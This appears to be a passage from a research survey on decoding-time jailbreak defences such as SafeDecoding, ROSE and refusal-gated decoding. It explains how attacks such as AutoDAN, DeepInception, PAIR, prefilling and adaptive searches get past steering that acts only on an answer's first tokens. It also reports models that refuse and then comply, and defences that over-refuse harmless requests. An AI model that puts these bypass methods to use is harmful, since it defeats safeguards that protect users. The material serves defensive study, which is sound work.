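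The researchers say they added the harm score because of this kind of error. GPT-4 reads each answer and grades it from 1 to 5. The score also helps to detect the error that favours steering. On Vicuna, the two measures largely agree. With SafeDecoding, AutoDAN had a success rate of 0% and an average harm score of 1.08. Across 50 answers, that average puts the total four points above the minimum, so at most one answer can have scored 5. Inserted phrases therefore don't explain Vicuna's low success rates.

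On Guanaco, the measures disagree. With SafeDecoding, DeepInception's success rate was just 2%, but its average harm score was 2.54. Suppose the 2% of answers without a refusal phrase all scored 5. The remaining 98%, which string matching counted as refusals, must still have averaged

$$\frac{2.54 - 0.02 \times 5}{0.98} \approx 2.5$$

Many answers that looked like refusals must therefore have contained something GPT-4 considered harmful. Some probably refused and then complied, as the researchers saw Guanaco do. Steering still helped, since the harm score without it was 4.34, but the 2% success rate makes it look much more effective than it was.

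Even together, the measures don't show what share of answers were seriously harmful. An average of 2.5 could mean that 37.5% of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1, or that half scored 2 and half scored 3. A developer would probably worry much more about the first case.

Judge models make mistakes too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring methods with human labels and tracks false positives separately, because each one inflates the reported attack success rate. For the methods that need a general-purpose judge model, the study uses one without the usual restrictions, since an ordinary model may refuse to process the harmful text it is meant to grade.

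### Newer models and attacks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026). They trained new experts with the original scripts and kept the default decoding settings. They ran seven attacks, most of them absent from the 2024 tests, on 520 harmful requests each. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, scored the answers. On average, SafeDecoding lowered the attack success rate only from 69.0% to 67.3% on Qwen and from 87.7% to 80.7% on Mistral.

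SafeDecoding had cut AutoDAN's success rate from 88% to 0% on Vicuna, but on Qwen it cut the rate only from 86.0% to 81.2%. PAIR's success rate on Qwen fell from 51.0% to 40.2%, while IFSJ's rose from 6.2% to 32.5%. Steering toward refusal can evidently make some answers worse, though the study doesn't explain why.

The change from string matching to a judge model can't fully explain the gap between the two studies. Zhao and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the harmfulness of Qwen's answers on a scale of 1 to 5 for three of the attacks. The averages were 4.00, 4.49 and 4.72 with SafeDecoding, and 4.61, 4.89 and 4.74 without it. Vicuna's averages with SafeDecoding had all been below 1.5, so Qwen did give more harmful answers than Vicuna.

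One possible reason is that the default settings suit Vicuna, the model on which Xu and colleagues examined them, better than they suit other models. Mistral's results suggest that its expert or settings were a poor fit. With SafeDecoding, 36.7% of plain AdvBench requests still succeeded, but adding an example of a refusal to the prompt reduced this to zero. Zhao and colleagues ran SafeDecoding as a baseline for their own detection method and don't report tuning it for each model. Their results are good evidence that the standard recipe doesn't transfer reliably, but tuning the expert and settings carefully might improve them.

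ROSE, which subtracts the logits under a harmful system prompt from those under a normal one, has had similarly uneven results. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it as a baseline against seven attacks in *TERM*. It lowered average attack success from 61.9% to 20.1% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 69.7% to 49.1% on Gemma 2 9B, and only from 58.6% to 55.0% on Qwen2.5-7B.

These attacks may have made Qwen about as willing to comply under the normal prompt as under the harmful one, which would leave little difference for ROSE to use. Dang and colleagues didn't report the logits that would confirm this. SafeDecoding and ROSE get their signals in different ways, yet both did little for Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that a steering method's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another.

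### Losing a refusal by chance

Even without a hostile prompt, a model that usually refuses a request will sometimes answer it when the decoder samples. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave each of 876 plain harmful requests to four models 20 times, with different temperatures and random seeds, and found that the models didn't refuse consistently.

A higher temperature makes the problem worse because it evens out the probabilities. If there are only two possible openings, a temperature of τ raises the odds between them to the power 1/τ. A model that opens with a refusal 95% of the time at temperature 1 has odds of 19 to 1. At temperature 2, the odds fall to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, and the chance of a refusal drops to 81%.

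Steering doesn't remove the risk that random sampling will pick a harmful token. Xu and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, but they also tried top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Attack success increased with *p*, because sampling could still pick harmful tokens that steering had made less likely.

A developer could compensate for a higher temperature with a bias. In the example above, adding a bias of about 2.9 to refusal openings before dividing by the temperature would restore the chance of refusal to 95%. But it would also make the model refuse more harmless requests. If a model wrongly refuses a cake recipe 0.1% of the time at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 increases this to 3%, and adding the bias increases it to 12%.

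Refusal-gated decoding, the method of Howard and colleagues, avoids this by leaving the logits unchanged. The decoder first generates a short greedy trial. If the trial matches a known refusal opening, the decoder returns the greedy answer. Otherwise, it discards the trial and samples exactly as it would have without the check. The software keeps its stored calculations for the prompt so that it doesn't have to process the prompt twice. For requests the model doesn't refuse, the check adds between one and three tokens on average and makes the typical response 2% to 4% slower. Writing a full greedy answer before deciding whether to sample would take almost twice as long as sampling alone.

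### How many refusals the gate saves

Howard and colleagues tested the gate on seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 2,650 harmful and harmless requests. Some requests came from WildJailbreak, but the researchers used only its plain requests, so they did not test the gate against attacks. They first recorded which requests each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each request at each temperature tested.

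At temperature 2.0, ordinary sampling preserved an average of 91.9% of the refusals from greedy decoding, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The largest loss was for Qwen3.8-27B on the WildJailbreak requests, where ordinary sampling preserved 84.0% of the refusals and the gate preserved 96.1%.

The risk is greater when someone can ask repeatedly. For 14.5% to 38.2% of the requests that a model had refused under greedy decoding, depending on the model, ten tries with ordinary sampling produced at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. With the gate, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%. If every request had the same 8% chance of losing its refusal on each try, 57% of requests would lose it at least once in ten tries. The observed shares were much lower, partly because the 8% average counts some garbled text as lost refusals, and probably also because some requests were much more likely than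 others to lose their refusals.

Higher temperatures were less of a problem for requests that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. Only 0.7% to 1.4% of the sampled answers to these requests were harmful.

The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if at least two of three judge models classified it as one. Three of the researchers also labelled 50 answers by hand, and the judge models' majority vote matched the human majority on 45. In all five disagreements, the judge models' vote classified the answer as a refusal and the human majority did not. The judge models may therefore overcount refusals slightly, with or without the gate.

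String matching on refusal openings would have been much less reliable here, because models vary their wording more at high temperatures. When Qwen2.5-7B was given harmful requests that it refused under greedy decoding, the share of answers that began with a recognised refusal phrase fell from 72.5% at temperature 1 to 47.3% at temperature 2. The share of coherent answers that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, so most of the apparent drop in refusals was a change in phrasing.

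The gate has the same weakness because it also relies on a list of openings. It missed 20.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's greedy refusals, though only about a fifth of those became other answers when the decoder sampled. It missed just 2.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's greedy refusals, but 40% of those became other answers. Across all seven models, the missed refusals most often began by deflecting or objecting to the request rather than explicitly declining it. A longer list would catch more of them but might also match the start of helpful answers.

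### Preserving refusals and adding them

Howard and colleagues also compared the gate with SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 2.0. Both methods preserved at least 98% of the model's greedy refusals, but their overall refusal rates differed greatly. The table gives the results for JailbreakBench, which matches harmful requests with harmless ones, and for the WildJailbreak requests.

| Result | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated decoding |
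|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, JailbreakBench | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Harmful requests refused, WildJailbreak | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless requests answered, JailbreakBench | 33.9% | 86.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 70.9% | 91.9% |

SafeDecoding adds refusals that the model wouldn't have given by itself. On the WildJailbreak set, this stopped many more harmful requests but also prevented many useful answers. The gate can only keep refusals the model already gives under greedy decoding, including mistaken ones.

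The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SafeDecoding. No official expert was available for Llama 3.1, so the researchers used the one for Llama 3. A better-matched expert might refuse fewer harmless requests. Their software could also normally access only the 20 most probable tokens from each model, which sometimes left too few shared candidates.

The two methods solve different problems, so neither is clearly better. The gate keeps high-temperature sampling from weakening a model's existing refusals with little extra compute, but it can't help once a jailbreak has made the greedy answer compliant. SafeDecoding can change that answer, at least on models where its expert works well.

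### Attackers who know about the defence

The jailbreak tests in SafeDecoding and ROSE all used attacks that were not designed to counter the steering, which probably makes the results look better than they would against a determined attacker. Automated attacks such as GCG search for a prompt that makes a particular model comply. A search that uses only the original model doesn't select for prompts that also work on the expert, but an attacker who knew about the expert could search for prompts that work on both.

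These experiments don't show how much harder that would be. The expert is a lightly tuned copy of the original model, so the two may share many weaknesses. Vicuna's expert alone complied with 18% of the PAIR prompts, even though no one had designed them to attack it.

Xu and colleagues recognise that their work may lead to attacks designed to bypass SafeDecoding. They suggest randomising the steering strength α and the steering window *m* so that an attacker can't predict them, but leave this for future research. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, to later work.

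The closest available test comes from research on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model draft several tokens at a time for a larger one to check. Some versions relax the check to save more time, which can let through unsafe tokens that the larger model would have avoided. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a defence that corrects only the first few positions of the answer. The researchers tested it against attacks that delay the harmful behaviour until after those positions, and report that it remained effective because the early corrections kept the rest of the answer close to what the larger model would have written.

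This is encouraging for methods that steer only a few tokens, but the setting is quite different. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in text that the model reads, and the defence tries to restore the larger model's normal behaviour. SafeDecoding has to steer the main model away from what it would normally do, because the jailbreak has already made that model likely to comply. After two tokens, the same model continues the answer without steering, with the attacker's prompt still in place.

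## Does a refusal opening change the rest of the answer?

A refusal opening usually changes the rest of the answer when the request is plainly worded. Steering the first few tokens makes refusal openings more common, but the model then continues on its own. In one experiment, forcing a refusal opening sharply reduced harmful answers, even from models with no safety training. The effect is weaker under attack. Among 250 answers generated with SafeDecoding, 31 first refused and then agreed to help. In models that reason before they answer, the outcome often depends on the reasoning, which comes before any refusal opening.

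### What steering leaves unchanged

A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the request and the tokens before it. Steering with a window of *m* tokens changes the first *m* factors in that product and leaves the others alone. Let *x* be the request, *o* the first *m* tokens of the answer and *c* the continuation, with *p* for the original model's probabilities and *q* for the steered ones. Then

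$$q(o, c \mid x) = q(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

The last factor depends only on the original model. The model reads only the text so far, which doesn't show whether steering changed the choice of a token. After "I cannot", it therefore continues a steered answer exactly as it would an unsteered or prefilled answer with the same opening.

This limits how far steering can reduce harm. Let *r* be the probability of a refusal opening, $h_R$ the probability that an answer turns out harmful after such an opening, and $h_C$ the same probability after any other opening. The overall harm rate is

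$$H = r\,h_R + (1-r)\,h_C$$

Suppose harm follows 12.4% of refusal openings and 90% of compliant ones. If an attack has cut refusal openings to 10% of answers, the harm rate is about 82%. A bias of about 6.1 would raise refusal openings to 98% and cut the harm rate to 14%. Most of the remaining harm would come from answers that open with a refusal. Raising the bias to 10 would make nearly every answer open with a refusal, but the harm rate would still be about 12.4%, because no bias can push it below $h_R$, the harm rate after a refusal opening.

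The floor depends on which refusal openings the decoder makes more likely. Adding the same bias to all of them leaves their relative frequencies, and therefore $h_R$, unchanged. An expert model can shift the mix toward particular wordings, which lowers the floor if those wordings lead to harm less often.

A developer can't safely estimate $h_R$ from the refusals a model gives without steering, because most of them are responses to requests the model was already inclined to refuse. Suppose half of all requests are plain and half are jailbreaks. The model refuses 95% of the plain requests, and 1% of those refusals turn harmful. It refuses 5% of the jailbreaks, and 30% of those refusals turn harmful. About 2.5% of all the refusals the developer sees therefore turn harmful. If steering then raises refusal openings to 98% for both kinds of request, the share rises to 15.5%. This happens because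 many more of the refusals are now responses to jailbreaks, even though the model's behaviour after a refusal opening hasn't changed for either kind of request.

### Forcing a refusal on models without safety training

The most direct evidence on $h_R$ comes from Qi and colleagues, who prefilled refusal openings and let the model write the rest. They used the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had pretraining but no safety training. Any drop in harm therefore had to come from the prefilled words and what the models had learned about ordinary text. GPT-4 judged the full answers, so the prefilled words alone couldn't count as a refusal.

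The table gives the share of the HEx-PHI instructions that drew a harmful answer.

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With each of the five refusal openings Qi and colleagues tried, Llama's harm rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. They think this makes sense because text that starts by declining a request usually doesn't go on to fulfill it, and a model can learn that pattern in pretraining.

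The effect depends heavily on the opening's wording. Adding "but I cannot" to "I apologize" cut the remaining harm by a factor of about seven for Llama and fourteen for Gemma. The added words commit the sentence to declining something, whereas almost anything can follow an apology alone. A short steering window may therefore end before words like "but I cannot", leaving the model to add them itself, as chat models often do. In tests by Howard and colleagues, 87 of the 91 refusals that Qwen2.5-7B gave to harmful JailbreakBench requests under greedy decoding began "I'm sorry, but I".

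The forced openings could make little difference in the chat versions of the same models, because Llama's harm rate was already zero and Gemma's was only 2.1%, which fell to zero. The base-model results show that a refusal opening can change a whole answer. They probably understate $h_R$ under attack, though, because the HEx-PHI instructions are plain requests, with no jailbreak text in *x* to pull the continuation toward compliance.

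### Why safety training is concentrated in the opening

Qi and colleagues contrast shallow safety alignment, which acts mainly on the opening, with deep safety alignment, which would let a model recover after a harmful start. To find out which description fits existing chat models, they paired the HEx-PHI instructions with harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They gave each instruction, followed by successively longer parts of its harmful answer, to a chat model and to the base model from which developers had made it. At each position *k* they computed

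$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before that position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Safety training had changed how the models begin an answer far more than how they continue a harmful one.

The researchers trace this to how developers train chat models. People who write example answers rarely write one that starts to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In later training, developers reward the model based on answers it generates itself. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so this training includes almost no examples of recovering from one.

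Divergence could decline partly because, once an answer is well under way, the text largely determines many of the next words, so any two fluent models might agree more at later positions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the same chat models readily continued harmful text in a separate prefilling experiment, and Qi and colleagues raised the later divergence by retraining.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* also reports evidence from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that the opening matters. Six steps of training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens the most. The training also changed the probabilities of later tokens, so the result doesn't prove that the opening alone was responsible.

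The divergence curve is somewhat encouraging for steering, because safety training that acts mainly on the opening was enough to bring harm on plain requests close to zero, and a decoder that acts on the same tokens might do well too. But the curve is measured on harmful answers, so it shows what chat models do after a bad start, not how reliably they stick to a refusal that a decoder has started for them.

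### Answers that refuse and then comply

SafeDecoding provides the clearest evidence that a refusal opening sometimes doesn't change the rest of the answer. Xu and colleagues report as a limitation that 31 of 250 answers first rejected a harmful request and then agreed to it. They call such cases rare, although 12.4% is a lot for a safety mechanism. They don't say which models or attacks produced the 250 answers, or how many of the answers opened with a refusal. If some didn't, then more than 12.4% of those that did went on to agree. But an answer can agree to a request without providing anything harmful, so the figure is only a rough estimate of $h_R$.

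The paper's example comes from Guanaco under DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in a story. The answer apologises and explains that an AI assistant can't write the story. It then offers a general overview of what the characters might discuss, and begins one. The model refuses to write the story but not to discuss the harmful subject. An opening such as "I am sorry, but I am not able to" doesn't determine what the model is declining, so the rest of the sentence can decline something unimportant.

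The results for this attack on four models show that steering can fail in two ways. With SafeDecoding on, the table gives the share of answers that contained a listed refusal phrase and the average harm score on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Answers with a refusal phrase | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 1.08 |
| Falcon | 100% | 1.18 |
| Guanaco | 98% | 2.54 |
| Dolphin | 0% | 3.60 |

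With Dolphin, steering never produced a recognisable refusal. With Guanaco, it produced refusal phrases almost every time, and the harmful content came after them. Stronger steering might help Dolphin, but it would do little for Guanaco, because the refusal phrases it promotes were already appearing.

Using a different expert model didn't make Guanaco's answers less harmful either. When Xu and colleagues replaced its expert with the "universal" one, the average harm score rose slightly, to 2.86, and 94% of answers still contained a refusal phrase. We would expect this from the factorisation, since neither expert affects how Guanaco continues from a given opening.

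Answers that open with a refusal but are not refusals overall seem to be less common without steering or an attack. Howard and colleagues' results for 2,000 plain WildJailbreak requests imply that judge models classified about 0.3% to 3% of the greedy answers with a known refusal opening as non-refusals, depending on the model that wrote them, when given the full answers. Half of the requests were harmless, so many of these answers were probably harmless too. The gap between 3% and SafeDecoding's 12.4% could come from the attacks, the older models or the steering, and no experiment separates these causes.

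The reverse pattern, in which a model begins by complying and then declines, is rarer still. Howard and colleagues found it in 31 of 8,512 refusals generated with greedy decoding by seven models. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content.

### How judges score a mixed answer

An answer that refuses and then complies is both a refusal and a harmful answer, and some scoring methods can't record both. StrongREJECT, a scoring method in which a judge model rates answers to harmful requests, is an example. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, give its formula as

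$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refusal}) \times \frac{\text{specificity} + \text{convincingness}}{2}$$

where refusal is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the judge marks an answer as a refusal because of its opening, the score is zero, however detailed the harmful text that follows. A careful judge may notice the change of course, but the formula gives it no way to record a partial refusal.

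In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe a classifier that separately labels whether a request is harmful, whether the answer refuses and whether the answer is harmful. They separated the last two labels because over-refusal can't be detected from harm alone. If someone asks how to kill a Python process, a refusal and a helpful answer are both harmless. The separation is also useful for testing steering, since it lets a judge label an answer as both a refusal and harmful. When Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge for comparison, they prompted it to assess harm only if the answer didn't refuse, so it couldn't give both labels.

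They also measured how poorly stock phrases identify refusals, even without steering. An early version of the classifier erred mostly on answers that complied but included warnings or caveats. Some of these first treated a harmless question as dangerous and then answered it helpfully. On a test built around such complex answers, a keyword detector had an F1 score of 71.0 for recognising refusals, compared with 92.8 for WildGuard and 98.1 for GPT-4.

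Human labels are also imperfect, especially for harm. Annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer refused, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.50 for whether an answer was harmful. Estimates of $h_R$ depend on the harm labels, so small differences between estimates may not be meaningful.

### Do the words cause the refusal or report it?

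When a model writes "I'm sorry", those words might cause the refusal, or they might only reflect a refusal that its internal computation has already determined. If they only reflect it, adding them to an answer that was going to comply could leave most of the answer unchanged.

Howard and colleagues found that a model's activations predict a refusal before it starts writing the answer. For each of seven models, they trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of 1,000 requests. On 500 other requests, the classifier predicted whether the model's greedy answer would be a refusal with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.996. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random refused request higher than a random answered one. The researchers also used these 500 requests to choose the classifier's settings, so the figures may be slightly optimistic.

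The refusal's wording emerges late in the model's computation. Howard and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the final output step to intermediate layers, to see which token ranked highest at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B. In 17 refusals, at the position where the model goes on to write "sorry", that word first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23 of 28. They caution that this shows when a particular word becomes the top prediction and doesn't locate a point at which the model decides to refuse.

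The classifier has a similar limitation. It may partly detect harmful topics, which these models usually refuse, because half of its training requests were harmful and half were harmless. In a separate test on harmful requests alone, activations at the same position also distinguished ten kinds of harm, with an average AUROC of 0.937. Neither result shows that the model uses this information to decide whether to refuse.

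Information can be easy to read from a model's activations at a layer where removing it barely changes the model's behavior. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) studied language models that accept speech, and looked for activations that distinguish harmful spoken requests from harmless ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they could read this distinction almost perfectly at every layer they tested within the language model, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. Removing it at layer 8 barely affected the model's tendency to open with a refusal, while removing it at layer 16 reduced that tendency about 70 times as much.

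Qi and colleagues' base-model experiment is better evidence about cause, because they changed the opening and kept the request the same. Llama's harm rate fell by at least 52 percentage points, so the opening had a large effect of its own and did not merely reflect a decision the model had already made. The two findings are compatible, because the request shapes the model's internal state, which usually determines the opening, and both the request and the opening influence the continuation. This is why $p(c \mid x, o)$ in the factorisation depends on *x* as well as *o*. A forced refusal works when the opening has more influence than the request, so an attacker can try to write a request that leads the model to comply despite the opening.

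Howard and colleagues also found some evidence that the exact wording of a refusal affects the model's internal state. At a temperature of 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's sampled answers departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens. Some of these opened with a different refusal phrase. In those answers, an internal feature associated with refusal was active at 26% of the first four token positions, compared with 56% in answers that kept the greedy wording. A less typical refusal might therefore have less influence on the rest of the answer. But the feature may simply respond to familiar phrases, so its lower activity doesn't prove that these refusals are more likely to fail.

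### When first-token scores and behaviour diverge

Foo and Lee also measured how well the first token predicts the finished answer. They made a list of tokens that usually begin refusals, *R*, and another of tokens that usually begin compliant answers, *C*. From the logits *z* for the first token they computed

$$G = \ln \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \ln \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t}$$

*G* is the logarithm of how many times more likely the refusal tokens are than the compliance tokens. Adding a bias of *b* to the logit of every refusal token raises *G* by exactly *b*, so *G* is in the same units as the steering bias.

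The researchers lowered *G* by removing a pattern from the models' internal activations. They then took the harmful spoken requests that each model had previously refused and counted how many now got a harmful answer. The table includes a rough estimate of *G* after the change, which is the sum of the first two columns.

| Model | *G* before | Change in *G* | Estimated *G* after | Refusals turned into harmful answers |
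|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

Similar changes in the first-token scores had very different effects on the answers. The models' starting values may explain much of this. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started so high that they probably still favoured refusal afterwards, by about 230 to 1 and 9 to 1. Foo and Lee acknowledge that the starting values may have contributed. They also warn that the starting values and the changes come from separate runs, so the estimates in the fourth column are approximate. Even so, Voxtral seems to have ended with a lower *G* than Qwen2.5-Omni while fewer of its refusals turned harmful, so the first token probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

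This is indirect evidence about logit steering. The researchers pushed the models toward compliance, whereas a safety decoder pushes toward refusal. They also changed the activations at every token, which altered both the opening and the continuation. A logit bias on the first token would have changed only the opening.

They made a more direct comparison on 180 of Qwen2.5-Omni's answers. Whether *G* was positive or negative matched a judge's reading of the full text in 81% of cases. When one group of tokens was at least 20 times as likely as the other, the match rose to 97%. A strong first-token preference is therefore a good sign of how this model will answer when its scores are unmodified. A decoder can create the same preference with a bias, but the bias wouldn't create the internal state that normally accompanies it, so the 97% can't be taken as the success rate of a steered refusal.

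### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before the answer that the user sees, and this reasoning can also affect whether they refuse. These models therefore have two openings that a decoder can steer, the start of the reasoning and the start of the final answer, and steering one may have quite different effects from steering the other.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on 2,446 harmful and borderline requests. For each request, each model wrote five separate chains of thought and five answers from each chain. StrongREJECT scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning influences the outcome, answers that share a chain of thought should vary less than the full set of answers to the same request.

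| Model | Average spread for a request | Average spread with the reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores. Some of its decline is a statistical effect, because five answers tend to show less spread than 25 even if the reasoning has no influence, especially when one outcome is rare. This effect can't explain the drop of more than 90% for GPT-OSS-20B, or the requests for which the chain of thought fully determined the score. For one such request, the answers from five chains had average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with no variation within any chain.

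To find where in the reasoning the outcome was decided, the researchers chose 32 requests of this kind for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a chain of thought and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the spread fell sharply near the start of the reasoning, often after a single sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually. The researchers selected requests for which the reasoning was decisive, so these patterns may not hold for requests that a model almost always refuses or almost always answers.

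Small differences in the first sentence could have large effects on the distilled model, which was trained to imitate the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. For the same request, two first sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 completions each. In the published examples, sentences that described someone asking for something harmful almost always led to refusal. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, possibly because both models learned this behavior from DeepSeek-R1.

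GPT-OSS-20B's developers explicitly trained it to reason about safety policies. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a model trained by imitation may learn the form of deliberation without all of its function. But GPT-OSS-20B is also more than twice as large as the distilled model, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

Given these results, steering only the first few tokens of the output looks unpromising for the distilled models. Many of the published chains of thought begin "Okay, so", whether they end in refusal or compliance. A two-token window would cover roughly those words and stop before the part of the sentence that affects the outcome. A decoder could instead steer the whole first sentence toward a description of the user's request, but the experiments prefilled such sentences and didn't test steering toward them.

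Steering the start of the final answer has a different problem. The model has already generated its reasoning, which influences both the opening and the continuation. In GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning almost completely determines whether the model complies or refuses. If it favors compliance, refusal openings may be so improbable that an ordinary bias has no visible effect. A bias large enough to force a refusal opening would make it contradict the reasoning, and these experiments don't show whether the rest of the answer would follow the opening or the reasoning.

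## What happens when the attacker has written the start of the answer?

Steering that acts only on an answer's first tokens does almost nothing against prefilling, because the attacker has already written those tokens. In a test on three models, SafeDecoding left the success rate of prefilling nearly unchanged, even though it stopped most other attacks on the same models. Prefilling works because chat models seldom return to a refusal once a harmful answer has begun. The same problem may affect answers that turn harmful without prefilling, but researchers have tested steering much less in those cases.

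### Prefilling removes the part that steering controls

The probability of a steered answer is the steered probability of its opening times the original model's probability of the continuation. Prefilling replaces the opening with text that the attacker has chosen, *a*. If *a* fills the whole steering window, only the second factor is left:

$$q(c \mid x, a) = p(c \mid x, a)$$

The right-hand side contains no steering term, so the defended model behaves exactly like the undefended one. A stronger bias or a better expert model would not change this, because it would affect only the probability of an opening that the decoder no longer picks.

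Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which safety training has cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the rest of the answer would follow with certainty if that token were in place. The probability of the whole answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks safe in any test that only sends it requests. But an attacker who supplies the first token gets the harmful answer every time. Their example concerns safety training, but a decoder that steers only the opening has the same weakness by design.

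A longer window helps if it extends past the prefilled text. If the window is five tokens long and the attacker prefills two, the decoder can still steer three. But an attacker can prefill more text with almost no effort, while a longer window uses more of the developer's computing time and may cause more over-refusal.

Standard tests also give developers little reason to choose a long window. SafeDecoding's results on Vicuna levelled off at two tokens. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), which mixes the logits of models with different vocabularies, reports that its safety gains level off at a depth of six. In these tests the model writes its own opening, so the results don't show how much a longer window would help against prefilling.

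### Two ways to count the steering window

A decoder can count the "first *m* tokens" in two ways. It might count from the start of the answer, so that prefilled tokens use up the window. Two prefilled tokens would then use up all of SafeDecoding's window. Or it might treat the prefilled text as part of the input and count from the first token the model generates. Xu and colleagues say they steer the first *m* steps of decoding, which fits the second reading better, since a decoder takes no steps for text it is given.

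Under the second reading, steering still has some effect. Let *s* be the first *m* tokens the model writes after the prefilled text, and *c* everything after that. Then

$$q(s, c \mid x, a) = q(s \mid x, a)\; p(c \mid x, a, s)$$

The decoder can now steer *s*, but it has to start a refusal at a much less favourable point. Text seldom switches between declining a request and fulfilling it, so a refusal is unlikely once the prefilled text has started to comply. The prefilled text may also end in the middle of a sentence, where most refusals would be ungrammatical.

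A fixed bias would have to overcome this. If the unsteered model has a probability *p* of starting a refusal at that point, the bias that gives it an even chance is

$$b = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Raising the chance of a refusal from *p* to 50% requires a logit bias of 3.9 when *p* is 2%, 9.2 when it is 0.01%, and 13.8 when it is one in a million. Applied to every request, a bias of 9.2 would raise a 0.1% chance of refusing a cake recipe to 91%. A hosted service could apply the larger bias only to answers with prefilled text, but it would then refuse many users who prefill for harmless reasons, such as to set the format of an answer.

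SafeDecoding's expert model reads the text so far before the decoder adjusts any probabilities, but it may still continue a harmful answer much as the original model would. It learned only from answers that refuse at the start, and none of its training examples showed a model interrupting a harmful answer. If the two models give the same probabilities, so that *p′* = *p*, the formula *p* + α(*p′* − *p*) returns *p* however large α is.

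Even an expert that sometimes switches to refusing after the attacker's opening may not be enough to stop the answer. If the original model gives refusal almost no probability, the expert has to give it about 17% to outweigh the original model. An expert that gives it 1% raises the combined probability to only 3%. The overlap rule could also exclude refusal words entirely, as it may have done with Dolphin.

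Some indirect evidence suggests that learning to refuse at the start doesn't teach a model to turn back later. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) placed example answers in the prompt and prefilled six tokens of a compliant answer. Some examples refused immediately, while others began to comply and then turned back. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench, scored by a judge model.

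| Model | No examples | Immediate refusals | Answers that turn back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.1% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17.7% | 21.3% | 2.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 86.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 95.4% | 93.3% | 84.8% |

Examples of immediate refusals helped Falcon considerably but made little difference for the other four models. Examples that switched to a refusal partway through the answer worked much better on every model except Mistral. But on SorryBench, another set of requests, these examples left Vicuna-7B's rate almost unchanged, at 68.7% compared with 68.2% without examples. Putting examples in a prompt also works differently from tuning an expert, so these results are only an analogy for SafeDecoding.

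### SafeDecoding against prefilled answers

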